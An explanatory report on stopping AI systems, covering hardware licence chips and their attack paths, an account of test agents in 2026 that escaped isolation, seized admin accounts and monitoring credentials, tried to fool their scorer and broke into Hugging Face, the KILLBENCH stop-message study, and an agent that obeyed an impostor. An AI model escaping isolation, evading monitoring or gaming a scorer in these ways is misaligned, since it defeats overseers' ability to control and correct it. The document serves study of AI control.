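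A faulty random number generator is a more realistic concern. If a defect limited it to a trillion different numbers, it would soon repeat itself, and old licences would start to work again. Petrie suggests combining several sources of randomness in each block. He also proposes having some blocks build their nonces from a permanent counter. At one licence a day, the counter would use about 2,000 bits of memory in five years.

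The main benefit of having so many blocks is that an attacker with a stolen chip would have to disable all or most of them without damaging the circuits beside them. Suppose he can do this to any one block with 99.9% reliability. If the attempts are independent, his chance of succeeding with all 10,000 is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. Defenders of computer systems usually have to stop every attack while the attacker needs only one success, and Petrie argues that his design reverses this.

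Moving the switch into hardware makes it secure only if the chip's security blocks have no weakness in common, such as a shared design mistake or a stolen signing key. Petrie therefore wants each chip to mix several block designs, including some whose signatures a quantum computer couldn't forge and some that use no cryptography.

In the version without cryptography, the block and the authoriser share 10,000 secret bits, and each nonce selects 50 that the licence has to reveal. Petrie estimates that 100 licences would last five years and reveal at most 5,000 bits. An attacker who recorded them all would know about half of the next 50 bits and have to guess the other 25. At one guess a second, trying every combination would take 388 days. Some nonces will select fewer unknown bits, so the real margin is smaller, but the attacker would have to repeat the work for each block.

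Petrie proposes a design but reports no prototype. New hardware typically takes years to design and manufacture, and replacing the chips already in use would take even longer.

### Licences, enclosures and triggers

In 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, proposed AI chips that would run only with a valid "operating license". Axios reports that versions of this technology already exist, but that CNAS thinks they need hardening against sophisticated attempts to bypass them. CNAS also says that countries with access to advanced chips would have to coordinate to put the mechanism in all such chips. Otherwise, anyone refused a licence could buy a chip that didn't need one.

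Petrie first worked out a version for existing chips. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) puts the licence check in the chip's firmware, the built-in software that starts and manages the chip. Each licence is valid for one chip and a set number of clock cycles, the steps by which a chip keeps time. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last about six days at two billion a second. The chip counts down as it works and halts at zero unless it has another licence.

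To stop an owner from reusing a licence, the chip has to record each licence it has used in memory that nobody can rewrite. Petrie thinks existing chips may have only tens or hundreds of bits free for this. If a chip had 100 bits and used one per licence, each licence would have to run for about 18 days for the memory to last five years. The regulator might then have to wait up to 18 days for a chip to halt, or longer if the owner had saved up unused licences.

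Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six, but the paper reports only a design. Based on public documents, he thought the H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. The firmware design could be installed on chips already sold, unlike designs that need new hardware. But firmware is still software, and a flaw in one signed release could let owners keep using chips without a licence if those chips never received the fix.

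In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design called FlexHEG. They would seal the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, placed between the AI chip and the rest of the world. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the AI chip by blowing thousands of tiny fuses. The guarantee processor could enforce rules, such as a limit on how much computing goes into training one model, or require a licence for the AI chip to run at all. Petrie and colleagues consider an expiring licence the only reliable kind of remote off switch.

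The guarantee processor can check only what happens on the chip. If a model searches a program for flaws, the processor can't determine whether somebody plans to repair the flaws or exploit them. So FlexHEG could limit which models run and how much computing they use, but it couldn't directly enforce a rule against attacking software.

The designers also want to limit the power of whoever issues the licences, so they suggest that a chip with an expired licence could fall back on a permanent set of allowed uses, such as work on small clusters. This would protect owners from an abusive regulator, but it would also let a dangerous system keep running if it could operate within those uses. A loophole in the permanent rules might also last as long as the chip, since nobody could reliably force owners to update them.

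*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers versions that range from new hardware to changes in firmware or ordinary software. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) describe work on a proof of concept that uses off-the-shelf parts and costs less than $5,000 per unit. They did not intend it to meet all of their security requirements.

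The switch in Forzani's Princeton thesis instead waits for a 64-byte message from a trusted external monitor, then disables the graphics processor or slows it down. The circuit uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that the message is genuine, and a counter to reject old messages that are resent. It reads the message from the traffic to the chip's memory, at a point that neither the operating system nor the model can observe, and it has no software controls that could turn it off.

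Forzani wrote this circuit in the code that engineers use to specify chips, and added it to two graphics processor designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. In his tests, it accepted genuine messages, rejected repeated ones, and switched the processor off and on. Checking a message takes about 1,376 clock cycles, which is less than a millionth of a second at two billion cycles a second. The circuit would occupy less than a millionth of a typical graphics processor, about as much as two of Petrie's blocks. But an attacker with physical access would have to disable only one circuit instead of thousands.

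The thesis also includes a way to hide the trigger in ordinary-looking sentences, presumably so that nobody can recognise and block it. But Forzani found that statistical analysis could pick out these sentences, and that the decoding program looks different from a model's normal work. Detection matters because his switch, unlike an expiring licence, can't halt the chip if someone blocks the message.

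| Design | What halts the chip | What its designers built or tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS operating licence | The licence expires | Nothing; it is a policy proposal |
| Petrie's firmware licence | The permitted clock cycles run out | Nothing; he checked public documents for the features it needs |
| Petrie's embedded blocks | The allowance in each block reaches zero | Nothing; he estimated its size and its resistance to attack |
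| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor blocks the chip | A partial proof of concept, under way in 2024 |
| Forzani's switch | A genuine message arrives from the monitor | The circuit's logic, in two processor designs |

Nobody in this table has reported attacking a finished chip containing one of these switches. Forzani's tests are the most complete. They show that the logic works as he intended, but they don't show that it would withstand an attack by an expert with laboratory equipment.

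### Keys, factories and chips already sold

A licence is only as secure as the key that signs it, because anyone who stole the key could issue unlimited licences without touching a chip. Petrie suggests keeping keys in tamper-resistant devices, requiring several independent parties to sign, and using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key would unlock only one batch.

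With 10,000 blocks on each of a million chips and two licences a day for each block, the authoriser would also have to produce 20 billion signatures a day, or about 230,000 a second. No person could review these individually, so programs would have to approve most of them, on computers that receive requests from all over the world. Even if the switch on the chip were a fixed circuit, the decision to keep it on might then come from networked software, which is the weakness Triton exploited.

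Losing the keys would be as serious as having them stolen. If an attacker destroyed every copy, no chip could ever get another licence, so Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, though each backup must also be guarded. Firmware licensing also requires protecting the manufacturer's signing key, because anyone who has it could make firmware that lacks the licence check look genuine.

The factory is another point of attack. Somebody could alter the design of a chip, or of a few chips, so that the switch had a hidden way round it. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart a random sample of the finished chips and imaging their circuits. If 1% of the chips contained the alteration and inspectors always recognised it, a sample of 300 would include at least one such chip with a probability of

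1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

If only one chip in 10,000 had been altered, the probability of finding an altered chip in the sample would be about 3%. Sampling can therefore give good evidence that most chips are sound, but very little about a particular chip. This may be enough to prevent large-scale theft of computing power, since a thief would need thousands of altered chips, but it is less reassuring to someone who depends on one machine.

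Chips already sold are harder to control. A firmware update could add a licence check to some of them, but the owners would have to install it. Petrie suggests that governments require the update, or offer owners who install it easier approval for future purchases. Thieves and smugglers would ignore such rules, so their chips would have the check only if someone had installed it before they got them. FlexHEG's designers accept that some people will always have access to chips outside the system, and expect it to govern only the AI development that needs the most computing power.

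### Attacks on secure hardware

Companies already sell chips that protect data from the machine's owner, a technology called confidential computing. The chip keeps data encrypted in memory while it works, and can sign a report stating which software it is running. FlexHEG's designers expect early versions to build on these features, and the firmware design would use similar reports to show a regulator that a chip had installed the licence check.

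*New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a 2025 press article, reports that researchers with physical access have defeated secure enclaves in hardware from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. A signed report from a machine that someone has opened may therefore be false. If an off switch relies on such reports, a regulator could believe a chip still needed a licence after its owner had removed the check.

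These findings apply more directly to hardware switches that store secrets on the chip, such as Forzani's switch, FlexHEG and Petrie's blocks with shared keys, because confidential computing also has to keep a secret on a machine in the attacker's possession. Most of Petrie's blocks contain no secret. An attacker would have to alter them, which is usually harder than reading something from them, so the findings don't show that every hardware switch will fail.

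An attacker who has the chip and enough time to image or modify it can also copy its design or extract its secrets, according to the description of a 2025 talk at BSides Las Vegas, a security conference. The description names FlexHEG as a case where this matters. FlexHEG's designers themselves expect early versions to need physical inspections, because nobody could justify fully trusting the enclosures until they had been widely used.

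Manufacturers are extending the protection to larger systems. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, which the company announced in January 2026, encrypts every connection among the 72 graphics processors and 36 central processors in a rack. Earlier systems left some of those connections unencrypted. That is a product description rather than an independent test of how well the system resists attack. Encryption can protect the messages that operate an off switch, but it can't shut a system down, so the switch has to be built separately.

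### Thieves and the AI on the chip

Most of these designs are meant to stop people from using chips they shouldn't have. Petrie's main example of an attacker is a secret project with a billion dollars, trying to unlock at least 10,000 chips. An AI system that resists shutdown is a different kind of opponent, and a switch that works well against one kind may do little against the other.

| | Chip thief | AI running on the chip |
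| --- | --- | --- |
| Access | Can open the chip, block its signals and spend months on it | Can run programs on the chip, and perhaps reach other computers and people |
| Useful switch | A licence that expires unless someone renews it | A quick halt through a circuit that the AI's programs can't reach |
| Acceptable delay | Days or weeks | Seconds or minutes |
| Likely weak point | Physical tampering or a stolen key | Nobody notices the danger, or a licensing computer keeps renewing |

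An AI can't physically tamper with its own chip unless it persuades someone to help, so a tamper-proof enclosure adds little protection against it. Security against the AI depends more on how much of the switch its programs can reach. Petrie's embedded blocks expose little because each one does little besides generate numbers and check signatures. His firmware design exposes more because the limit is a program on the same chip the AI is using. FlexHEG's guarantee processor is a separate chip, but it is a general-purpose computer that accepts updates and examines complicated data from the AI. This makes it more flexible than a fixed circuit, but gives an attacker more code in which to find a flaw.

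If each licence lasts 12 hours, an AI could also keep acting for up to 12 hours after the authoriser decided to stop it. Cutting this to ten minutes would require 144 licences a day for each chip instead of two, and the authoriser would have to produce almost 17 million signatures a second for a million chips. Every licence request also sends data out of the building. Petrie puts this at about 10 kilobytes, although 10,000 nonces of 16 bytes each would come to 160 kilobytes. He notes that operators of data centres with no outside connection may worry about leaks, which is reasonable because random numbers look just like encrypted data and nobody could easily check what a request contained.

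Neither a licence nor a trigger helps if nobody realises that the AI is dangerous. Forzani's thesis assumes a monitor that sends the message. If that monitor had blind spots like those in Anthropic's monitoring, even a perfect circuit would not be triggered by the dangers it missed. Under a licensing scheme, the authoriser will keep signing licences unless it notices the problem.

A developer that runs its AI in its own data centre can cut the power, so it doesn't need a licence to stop the AI. It should be able to cut the power without using any computer the AI could reach. Many data centres let staff switch machines on and off over the network, which is convenient but makes the power switch another programmable device. A manual breaker is safer, and so is a relay that needs someone in the room to close it again. The control wires in Guillotine, the design by Mickens and colleagues, serve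 the same purpose inside the machine.

The online shop can't use any of these switches directly. Its agent's model runs on a provider's chips, probably alongside work for many other customers, and halting a chip would stop their work too. But the shop could keep the key that renews the agent's credentials in a small device with a physical switch. If the engineer turned the switch off, the renewals would stop and the credentials would expire within ten minutes, even if an attacker had taken over her computer.

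## Can a running system be stopped in time and in every place it runs?

Even a perfect off switch on one machine does not help if nobody uses it in time or if the system is also running elsewhere. Both problems arose in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in to find evidence that the agents were its own. It took another nine days to shut down the last running model from the family responsible for most of the attack.

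### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. It meant to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

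Around 26 May, a team at OpenAI saw agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives the following account of what came next:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people halted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to the evaluation | Nothing, because on-call staff advised that the run could continue |
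| 5 July | Staff found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | The service and the agents' credentials, but evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | Nothing |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Nothing at OpenAI |
| 19 July | Another alert came at 12:03 UTC | The active runs, starting at 17:37 |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in | All new runs of the evaluation, and most of the research environment's network access |
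| 23 July | Staff reported every workload of the research model's family shut down | Those workloads |
| 29 July | Staff found one more model from the family still running | That model |

Perez recounts that Hugging Face had meanwhile detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the intrusion to the agents on 20 July, when its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials.

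The alert on 19 July led to a halt, but only after five hours and 34 minutes. In that time, agents took over one of the underlying machines, created an administrator account and read 956 stored secrets. Some of these were credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the attack had started to threaten OpenAI's ability to detect it.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. It concludes that companies need several independent controls for preventing, detecting and limiting an attack, and should not assume any one of them is fully robust.

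For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three investigators, one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents sent an average of roughly ten messages a minute over five days, far more than anyone on duty could have read.

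OpenAI's report describes agents trying to cheat by finding solutions online, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. In both accounts, the agents were trying to pass a test, and they were hard to stop even though they were not trying to avoid shutdown.

METR did not examine how OpenAI detected the activity or responded to it, so the times in the table come from OpenAI's own account. METR also could not explain why many agents' runs ended early on 12 July, shortly before the attack wound down, so it is unclear how much Hugging Face's defenders contributed to the halt.

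### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

OpenAI has since changed what should happen after an alert. An automated monitor examines a model's written reasoning and tool use, and alerts security and research staff if it finds signs of dangerous behaviour. OpenAI aims to notify them within 30 minutes. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

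Under this rule, staff need a reason to let an evaluation continue, whereas on 27 June they needed a reason to stop it. But the rule might not have changed their decision that day. They knew that the activity was real and where it came from, and they still thought it could continue. If "false alarm" includes activity that staff recognise and consider harmless, they could make the same mistake again. OpenAI says it is also defining which kinds of behaviour require escalation and who has the authority to order a pause.

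Thirty minutes is a long time for software. If 1,200 agents each take one action a minute, they take

1,200 × 30 = 36,000 actions

while staff are deciding. If the notification also takes its full 30 minutes, the total is 72,000. At the same rate, the delay on 19 July would have allowed about 400,000 actions. The new procedure would be a large improvement on that, but the agents needed only a few successful actions to do serious damage.

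OpenAI therefore wants to remove the wait. Axios quotes its goal as "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". The company also told Congress about this work in a letter dated 2 September 2026. OpenAI said in the letter that it would monitor its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI developing automated shutdown capabilities for AI systems*, which draws on a Reuters report. The letter did not include the log of the attack that lawmakers had asked for, an omission that Representative Greg Casar called "deeply concerning".

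Digital Trends' *OpenAI is working on a ‘kill switch’ after an AI escaped* reports that OpenAI has also disclosed two outside evaluations in which its models unexpectedly reached the internet. OpenAI's technical report describes an intermediate step towards automatic shutdown: a system that would page staff and end the evaluation if they do not respond quickly. It would work like a dead man's switch, but would start only when an alert goes out.

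### Missed alarms and needless stops

A procedure that starts with an alert can't help if no alert comes. OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI reached that conclusion after it knew what the agents had done, and a future attack may look different. The monitor also relies partly on the agents' written reasoning, which newer models may be better at controlling. Anthropic's monitoring never caught half of its simulated attacks.

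A more sensitive monitor gives staff more false alarms to investigate. Suppose a company has 10,000 runs a day, of which five are dangerous. On one setting, the monitor catches four of the five and raises 20 false alarms. On a more sensitive setting, it catches all five but raises 500 false alarms. If each alert takes one person half an hour to investigate, the first setting requires 12 hours of work a day and the second about 252, or full-time work for more than 30 people. Under OpenAI's rule, a team too small for this would have to pause runs simply because it had not yet reviewed them.

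The company could also pause every run as soon as an alert arrived and investigate afterwards. Let p be the chance that an alert is genuine, h the damage a real attack does each minute, and c the loss from each minute of needless pausing. Pausing first is better on average when

p × h > (1 − p) × c, or equivalently p > c/(c + h).

Suppose an attack does $10,000 of damage a minute and a needless pause costs $100 a minute. Pausing the system before investigating an alert then loses less money on average if more than about 1% of alerts are genuine. If 5% are genuine and an investigation takes 30 minutes, letting the system run during it loses an average of 0.05 × 10,000 × 30 = $15,000 per alert, while pausing loses 0.95 × 100 × 30 = $2,850. The length of the investigation does not affect the choice, because both losses grow in proportion to it.

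For an evaluation like OpenAI's, an immediate automatic pause therefore looks better than a 30-minute wait. A pause wastes some computing time, but staff can resume the run if the alert was false. The case for pausing is weaker for an agent that is halfway through converting a database, or for any system that people need from minute to minute. It also depends on staff continuing to take alerts seriously, and they may start to resume runs without looking closely if 99 out of 100 alerts are false.

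### What keeps running after a halt

Halting an agent in one place can leave other copies running, along with anything the agent has set in motion. Perez describes control over agentic systems as divided among many actors, which means that a stop at one point may not end the activity elsewhere. For the online shop's coding agent, those actors include the model's provider, the cloud company, the code repository and the messaging service. If the engineer has to halt 20 separate things and each attempt succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all of them succeed is

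0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

She would leave something running almost one time in five. This also assumes that she has a complete list of what to halt.

To study how often people stop harmful AI systems, Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 reported incidents of AI harm. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means for one, while for many other harms the main thing missing was legal or institutional authority. The 80% may be too high for AI in general, because an incident that someone stops early is less likely to be reported.

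The July incident left several kinds of remnant:

| What can outlast a halt | Example from July 2026 | What it takes to remove it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Other copies or versions of the model | The model that OpenAI found on 29 July | A complete list of running models |
| Access the agents created | 22 administrator accounts | Deleting the accounts and rebuilding the affected machines |
| Access the agents took from others | Hugging Face's credentials | Action by Hugging Face, which had to replace them |
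| Files the agents left behind | Keys that other agents found and reused | Searching every place the agents could write to |
| Copied data | Four private code repositories | Finding every copy, which may be impossible |

Halting the earlier agents had not removed the keys they left in shared storage. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found those keys and used them to regain administrator access.

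Instructions can also outlast the agent that sent them. METR found that one agent had become a coordinator, and estimates that it sent about 10% of all assignments on the message board while it was active. Agents often passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that originated with the coordinator. The coordinator had taken over from an earlier agent, and if OpenAI had halted only the coordinator, the other agents could have carried on.

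Even without misbehaving, the shop's agent could leave similar traces, such as its nightly script or an order for stock that it sent to a supplier's agent. The engineer can delete the script if she knows about it, but only the supplier can cancel the order. A stop message may also arrive after the supplier has acted.

Training can also preserve unwanted behaviour, because restarting the same model on clean machines restores whatever it has learned. On 5 July, OpenAI took offline the shared service that agents had been using to communicate. But the research model had already been through training while agents were using the service this way, and within a day of evaluations resuming, its agents had found another way to leave messages.

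OpenAI is building a tool that can find and halt evaluations across the company by type of workload, agent or task. The tool should help stop copies that OpenAI runs itself, but it can't withdraw an order from a supplier or replace another company's credentials.

### Models that other people hold

OpenAI controlled the research model's parameters, so it could stop all training and use of the model, lock the parameters in restricted storage and remove the copies from their original locations. A developer that serves a model only from machines it owns or rents can also halt it for every customer. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from all users because the US government had ordered it to bar foreign nationals and it had no way to sort users by nationality.

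A developer that has published a model's parameters has no switch that stops every copy. Anyone who downloaded the file can run it on their own computers, without telling the developer or accepting later safety updates. The developer can take down its own copy and ask others to do the same, but it cannot remove copies from private machines. Theft of the parameters has the same effect, except that the developer may not know it has happened.

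| | Model served only by its developer | Model whose parameters others hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can halt it | The developer, and any company whose machines it uses | Each holder separately |
| What the developer can list | Every copy, if its records are complete | Only the copies it runs |
| Effect of revoking customers' access | They can no longer use the model | None on copies people run themselves |
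| Effect of one halt by mistake | Every customer loses the service | Other holders are unaffected |

Open release lets outside researchers study a model, and it lets a hospital keep using the model if the developer closes. But release is close to irreversible, which makes a dangerous model hard to stop. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) warn in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* that once a powerful model's parameters reach malicious actors or the public, preventing their use becomes very difficult.

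Barnett and colleagues, who work at MIRI, list ways to keep control before a model's parameters spread. They see no technological obstacle to authorities limiting open releases and offering controlled access now, but they think protecting parameters against theft would take significant effort. In their assessment, models that run only on particular hardware, or that nobody can retrain for dangerous purposes, do not yet exist even as working prototypes. The most mature options all depend on acting before the parameters spread.

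### Emergency measures

In an appendix, Barnett and colleagues give a preliminary, four-part list of what authorities could do if a dangerous system were already running outside its developer's control.

Authorities would first have to locate the machines the system was using, perhaps through its network addresses. Tools that recognise AI-generated text might also help. The search could be easy if the system had reached only a few data centres, but Barnett and colleagues think it could be effectively impossible if the system had spread across many home computers.

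Companies and governments could try to slow an AI system's spread. Cloud providers, financial services and online job platforms could verify that their customers are real people and confirm their identities, which would make it harder for the AI system to rent machines or earn money. Companies could look for flaws in their own systems in advance. Governments could run publicity campaigns asking people not to help the AI system.

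As a last resort, Barnett and colleagues suggest research into shutting down whole areas by switching off parts of the electrical grid, disabling electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, or using very widespread cyber weapons. They do not know whether such measures would work against a system that had spread far beyond data centres.

Stock markets, power grids and supply chains should have circuit breakers that interrupt a failure before it spreads. These limit the harm even if nobody can find the AI system that caused it.

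The first two measures work together. Suppose each running copy starts an average of 1.2 new copies before somebody shuts it down. After ten rounds, 100 copies become about 620. If identity checks and faster searches reduce the average to 0.8, about 11 remain. So the authorities don't have to find every copy at once, as long as they find copies faster than the system can replace them.

The third measure, cutting the grid, would do enormous harm because it would also cut power to water pumps, hospitals and the networks people would need to coordinate the shutdown. A data centre with its own generators might keep running after the surrounding homes lost power. A government seems unlikely to use such measures early, when the evidence is uncertain and the system has not yet spread.

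Barnett and colleagues rate tracking shipments of AI chips, inspecting data centres, and controls over a whole data centre, such as kill switches for its chips, as technologically ready now. These easier measures still need to be prepared in advance. They rate monitoring or restricting consumer computers as far from ready, so authorities have the fewest tools where a halt would be most difficult.

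### Services that people can't do without

People may be unwilling to halt a system even when they know where every copy is running. A shop might start with an agent that only fixes bugs, then let it answer customers, order stock and set prices. If the staff who used to do this work leave, the shop can no longer halt the agent without closing for the day.

Under the earlier formula, if a pause costs the shop $100 a minute, the shop should halt the agent when the chance of a real attack is above about 1%. If every sale depends on the agent and a pause costs $10,000 a minute, the threshold rises to 50%. The agent is as dangerous as before, but the shop now needs much stronger evidence to justify stopping it, and it will usually get that evidence later, after more damage.

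Sienicki and Sienicki note that failures can become correlated when essential institutions share models or infrastructure. Halting one provider's model has the same effect, because every service built on it stops. A company's fallback may also fail if its backup supplier uses the same model under another name.

Responders can also become dependent on AI. METR had only days to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts, so it gave much of the work to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. If those agents had run on a model that had to stay switched off, the investigation would have taken much longer. A security team that uses AI to read its alerts should be able to halt its main model without losing the monitor.

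Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could gradually lose influence by delegating more and more to AI systems. They add that delegation alone does not take control away, since people may still have the right to decide, other options, and institutions that can change the arrangement. The shop could preserve some of this control by switching its agent off for an afternoon every month and having staff do the work, which would also show which services stop when the agent does.

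### Telling an agent to stop

The owner of a website under attack by an AI agent usually can't access the machines the agent runs on, and may not know whose they are. But the agent has to read the website's pages, so the owner could put an instruction to stop on them. KILLBENCH, the test by Lee and colleagues, measures how well this works.

Lee and colleagues gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful tasks covering eight subjects, such as collecting personal data, spreading misinformation and scanning sites for weaknesses. The agents ran on Grok 4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.6 and a version of Qwen 3.5 altered to remove its refusals. Every agent that had not already refused its task saw the message meant to stop it on the second page it visited. The researchers counted a success only if the agent halted at once.

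Lee and colleagues compared four kinds of message: a direct command to stop, a legal notice citing computer-misuse laws, a string of text that a program had optimised to make models refuse, and AutoGuard. AutoGuard's wording came from an automated search for text that would lead a model to conclude that its task was illegitimate. They also showed each message to GPT-5.2 agents doing 250 harmless tasks.

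| Message | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | Not applicable | 78.7% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal notice | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Optimised string | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The highest halt rate was 98.1%, for AutoGuard with a version of Grok 4.3 that could see images. Averaged over all four messages, the rates ranged from 8.9% for Gemma 4 to 46.2% for GPT-5.2. If 700 agents were attacking a site, a message that halted 47.1% of them would leave about 370 running, and one that halted 98.1% would leave about 13.

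The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. A site that used the direct command would turn away almost every customer's shopping assistant. Lee and colleagues suggest placing messages only on sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. This would reduce the disruption, but honest customers' agents also need to make payments.

Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, tested only agents that browse the web, and measured whether agents halted, not whether the harmful task would have succeeded. In real use, some agents would never visit the page with the message, or would drop the text before the model read it. If the message reached only half of them, an average halt rate of 47.1% would fall to about 24%.

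Like a trained limit, the message works only if the model complies. When Lee and colleagues gave agents standing instructions to ignore such messages, AutoGuard's average halt rate fell to 16.4% and the direct command's fell to 7.7%. Anyone running an agent for a harmful purpose can add an instruction like that.

The altered Qwen model never refused a task on its own, but AutoGuard halted it in 39.5% of runs and the direct command did so in 36.4%. The legal notice worked in 0.2%. This suggests that the more effective messages rely partly on a model's tendency to follow instructions in the text it reads. Attackers use the same tendency to hijack agents, so developers are trying to remove it. If they succeed, agents will be harder to hijack, but websites will also find it harder to stop them with a message.

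Lee and colleagues propose a shared standard that would let sites state limits that agents must honour. Developers would still have to build agents that follow the standard, and attackers would choose agents that don't. To stop an agent without its cooperation, a site has to refuse its requests or replace the credentials it is using. This protects the site, but the agent can still try elsewhere.

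## Who may use the switch, and how is misuse prevented?

A switch can also fail by letting an unauthorized person use it. A stranger who can halt the online shop's coding agent can disrupt the business at any time, and an attacker who can halt an agent that defends a network can do so just before attacking. A company can require proof of identity or the agreement of several people, but either requirement can delay a legitimate stop. When a government orders the stop, people are more likely to dispute its authority and evidence than its identity.

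### A stranger posing as the owner

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes two weeks in which twenty AI researchers tried to make a group of agents misbehave. Each agent had its own virtual machine, an email account and access to Discord, a messaging service. Its owner had administrative control, but other people could talk to it too.

A researcher repeatedly asked Ash, an agent owned by another person, Chris, for private information about other users. Ash refused and referred the researcher to Chris. The researcher then changed their display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which stays the same when the display name changes, was not Chris's, and refused again. But when the researcher opened a new private channel under the false name, Ash had no record of the earlier conversation and accepted the researcher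 as its owner.

Ash then deleted the files holding its memory, tool settings and records of people, and gave the impostor administrative access. According to the case summary, it also complied with a system shutdown, but a screenshot caption describes it only as beginning to prepare one. The case shows that a model may check an identity in one conversation and not in the next, which makes the check a trained limit. It doesn't show how often such a trick would work, because it was one success against one agent in a study designed to find failures.

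Ash also tried to stop other agents. A researcher persuaded it to keep a link to a "constitution" that the researcher could edit, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to make other agents shut down. Ash sent one of them a manipulative email. In another test, a researcher with a genuine complaint pressed Ash until it agreed to leave the Discord server, but Ash's owner reversed this with a single message.

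### Checking who sent the order

Giving Ash its owner's permanent user ID would have helped, but only on Discord. Shapira and colleagues conclude that agents remain vulnerable if they rely on the identity a person presents instead of cryptographic proof or several independent checks.

For the shop, cryptographic proof could work like the chip licences described earlier. The engineer signs each stop order with a private key kept in a small device. The service that controls the agent's credentials checks the signature and a nonce, as a chip would, and confirms that the order names this agent and this action. It then checks its list of permissions to see whether the engineer may give such an order.

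Authentication establishes who sent an order, and authorisation checks whether that person is permitted to give it. Ash's error was in authentication. If a former employee's key still stopped the agent, the error would be in authorisation, because the signature would be genuine but the company would have left the employee on the list of permitted users.

The service should make these checks because it can cut off the agent regardless of what the model does. When Biyani and colleagues let models check signatures themselves, most stopped more reliably, but some kept working after confirming that the stop request was genuine.

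Checking a signature takes a fraction of a second, but finding the engineer can take much longer, as can retrieving her signing device if she left it at home. The company therefore needs another way to stop the agent, such as a manual breaker in a locked room, where the lock restricts access instead of a signing key. A signature also can't show that the engineer is honest, or that nobody has deceived or threatened her.

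### Keys that several people hold

Requiring several people to agree helps protect against a dishonest or deceived engineer. In the simplest version, each person signs the order separately and the service counts the valid signatures.

Another version splits one key into shares, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 7. A program picks a random slope, say 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16) to three different holders. Any two of them can combine their points to draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A single holder learns nothing about the key, because lines through one point can cross the axis anywhere. Real systems use very large whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock, and they use a curve instead of a line when three or more holders must combine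 their shares.

In the basic method of splitting an off switch's key, the holders have to put the key back together on one computer, so an attacker who controls that computer gets the whole key. Having each holder sign separately avoids this.

Suppose five people hold keys. Each has an 80% chance of responding within ten minutes and a 2% chance of having lost her key to an attacker, and all these events are independent.

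| Signatures needed | Chance that too few people respond in time | Chance that an attacker can force a stop | Holders an attacker must block to prevent a stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 in 3,100 | 1 in 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 260 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 in 17 | 1 in 13,000 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 in 3 | 1 in 310 million | 1 |

Requiring all five key holders to sign makes a false stop almost impossible, but the switch then usually fails in an emergency, and an attacker can disable it by keeping one holder away from her phone. The holders are also not really independent, because a public holiday could delay all their responses and one convincing email could deceive several of them.

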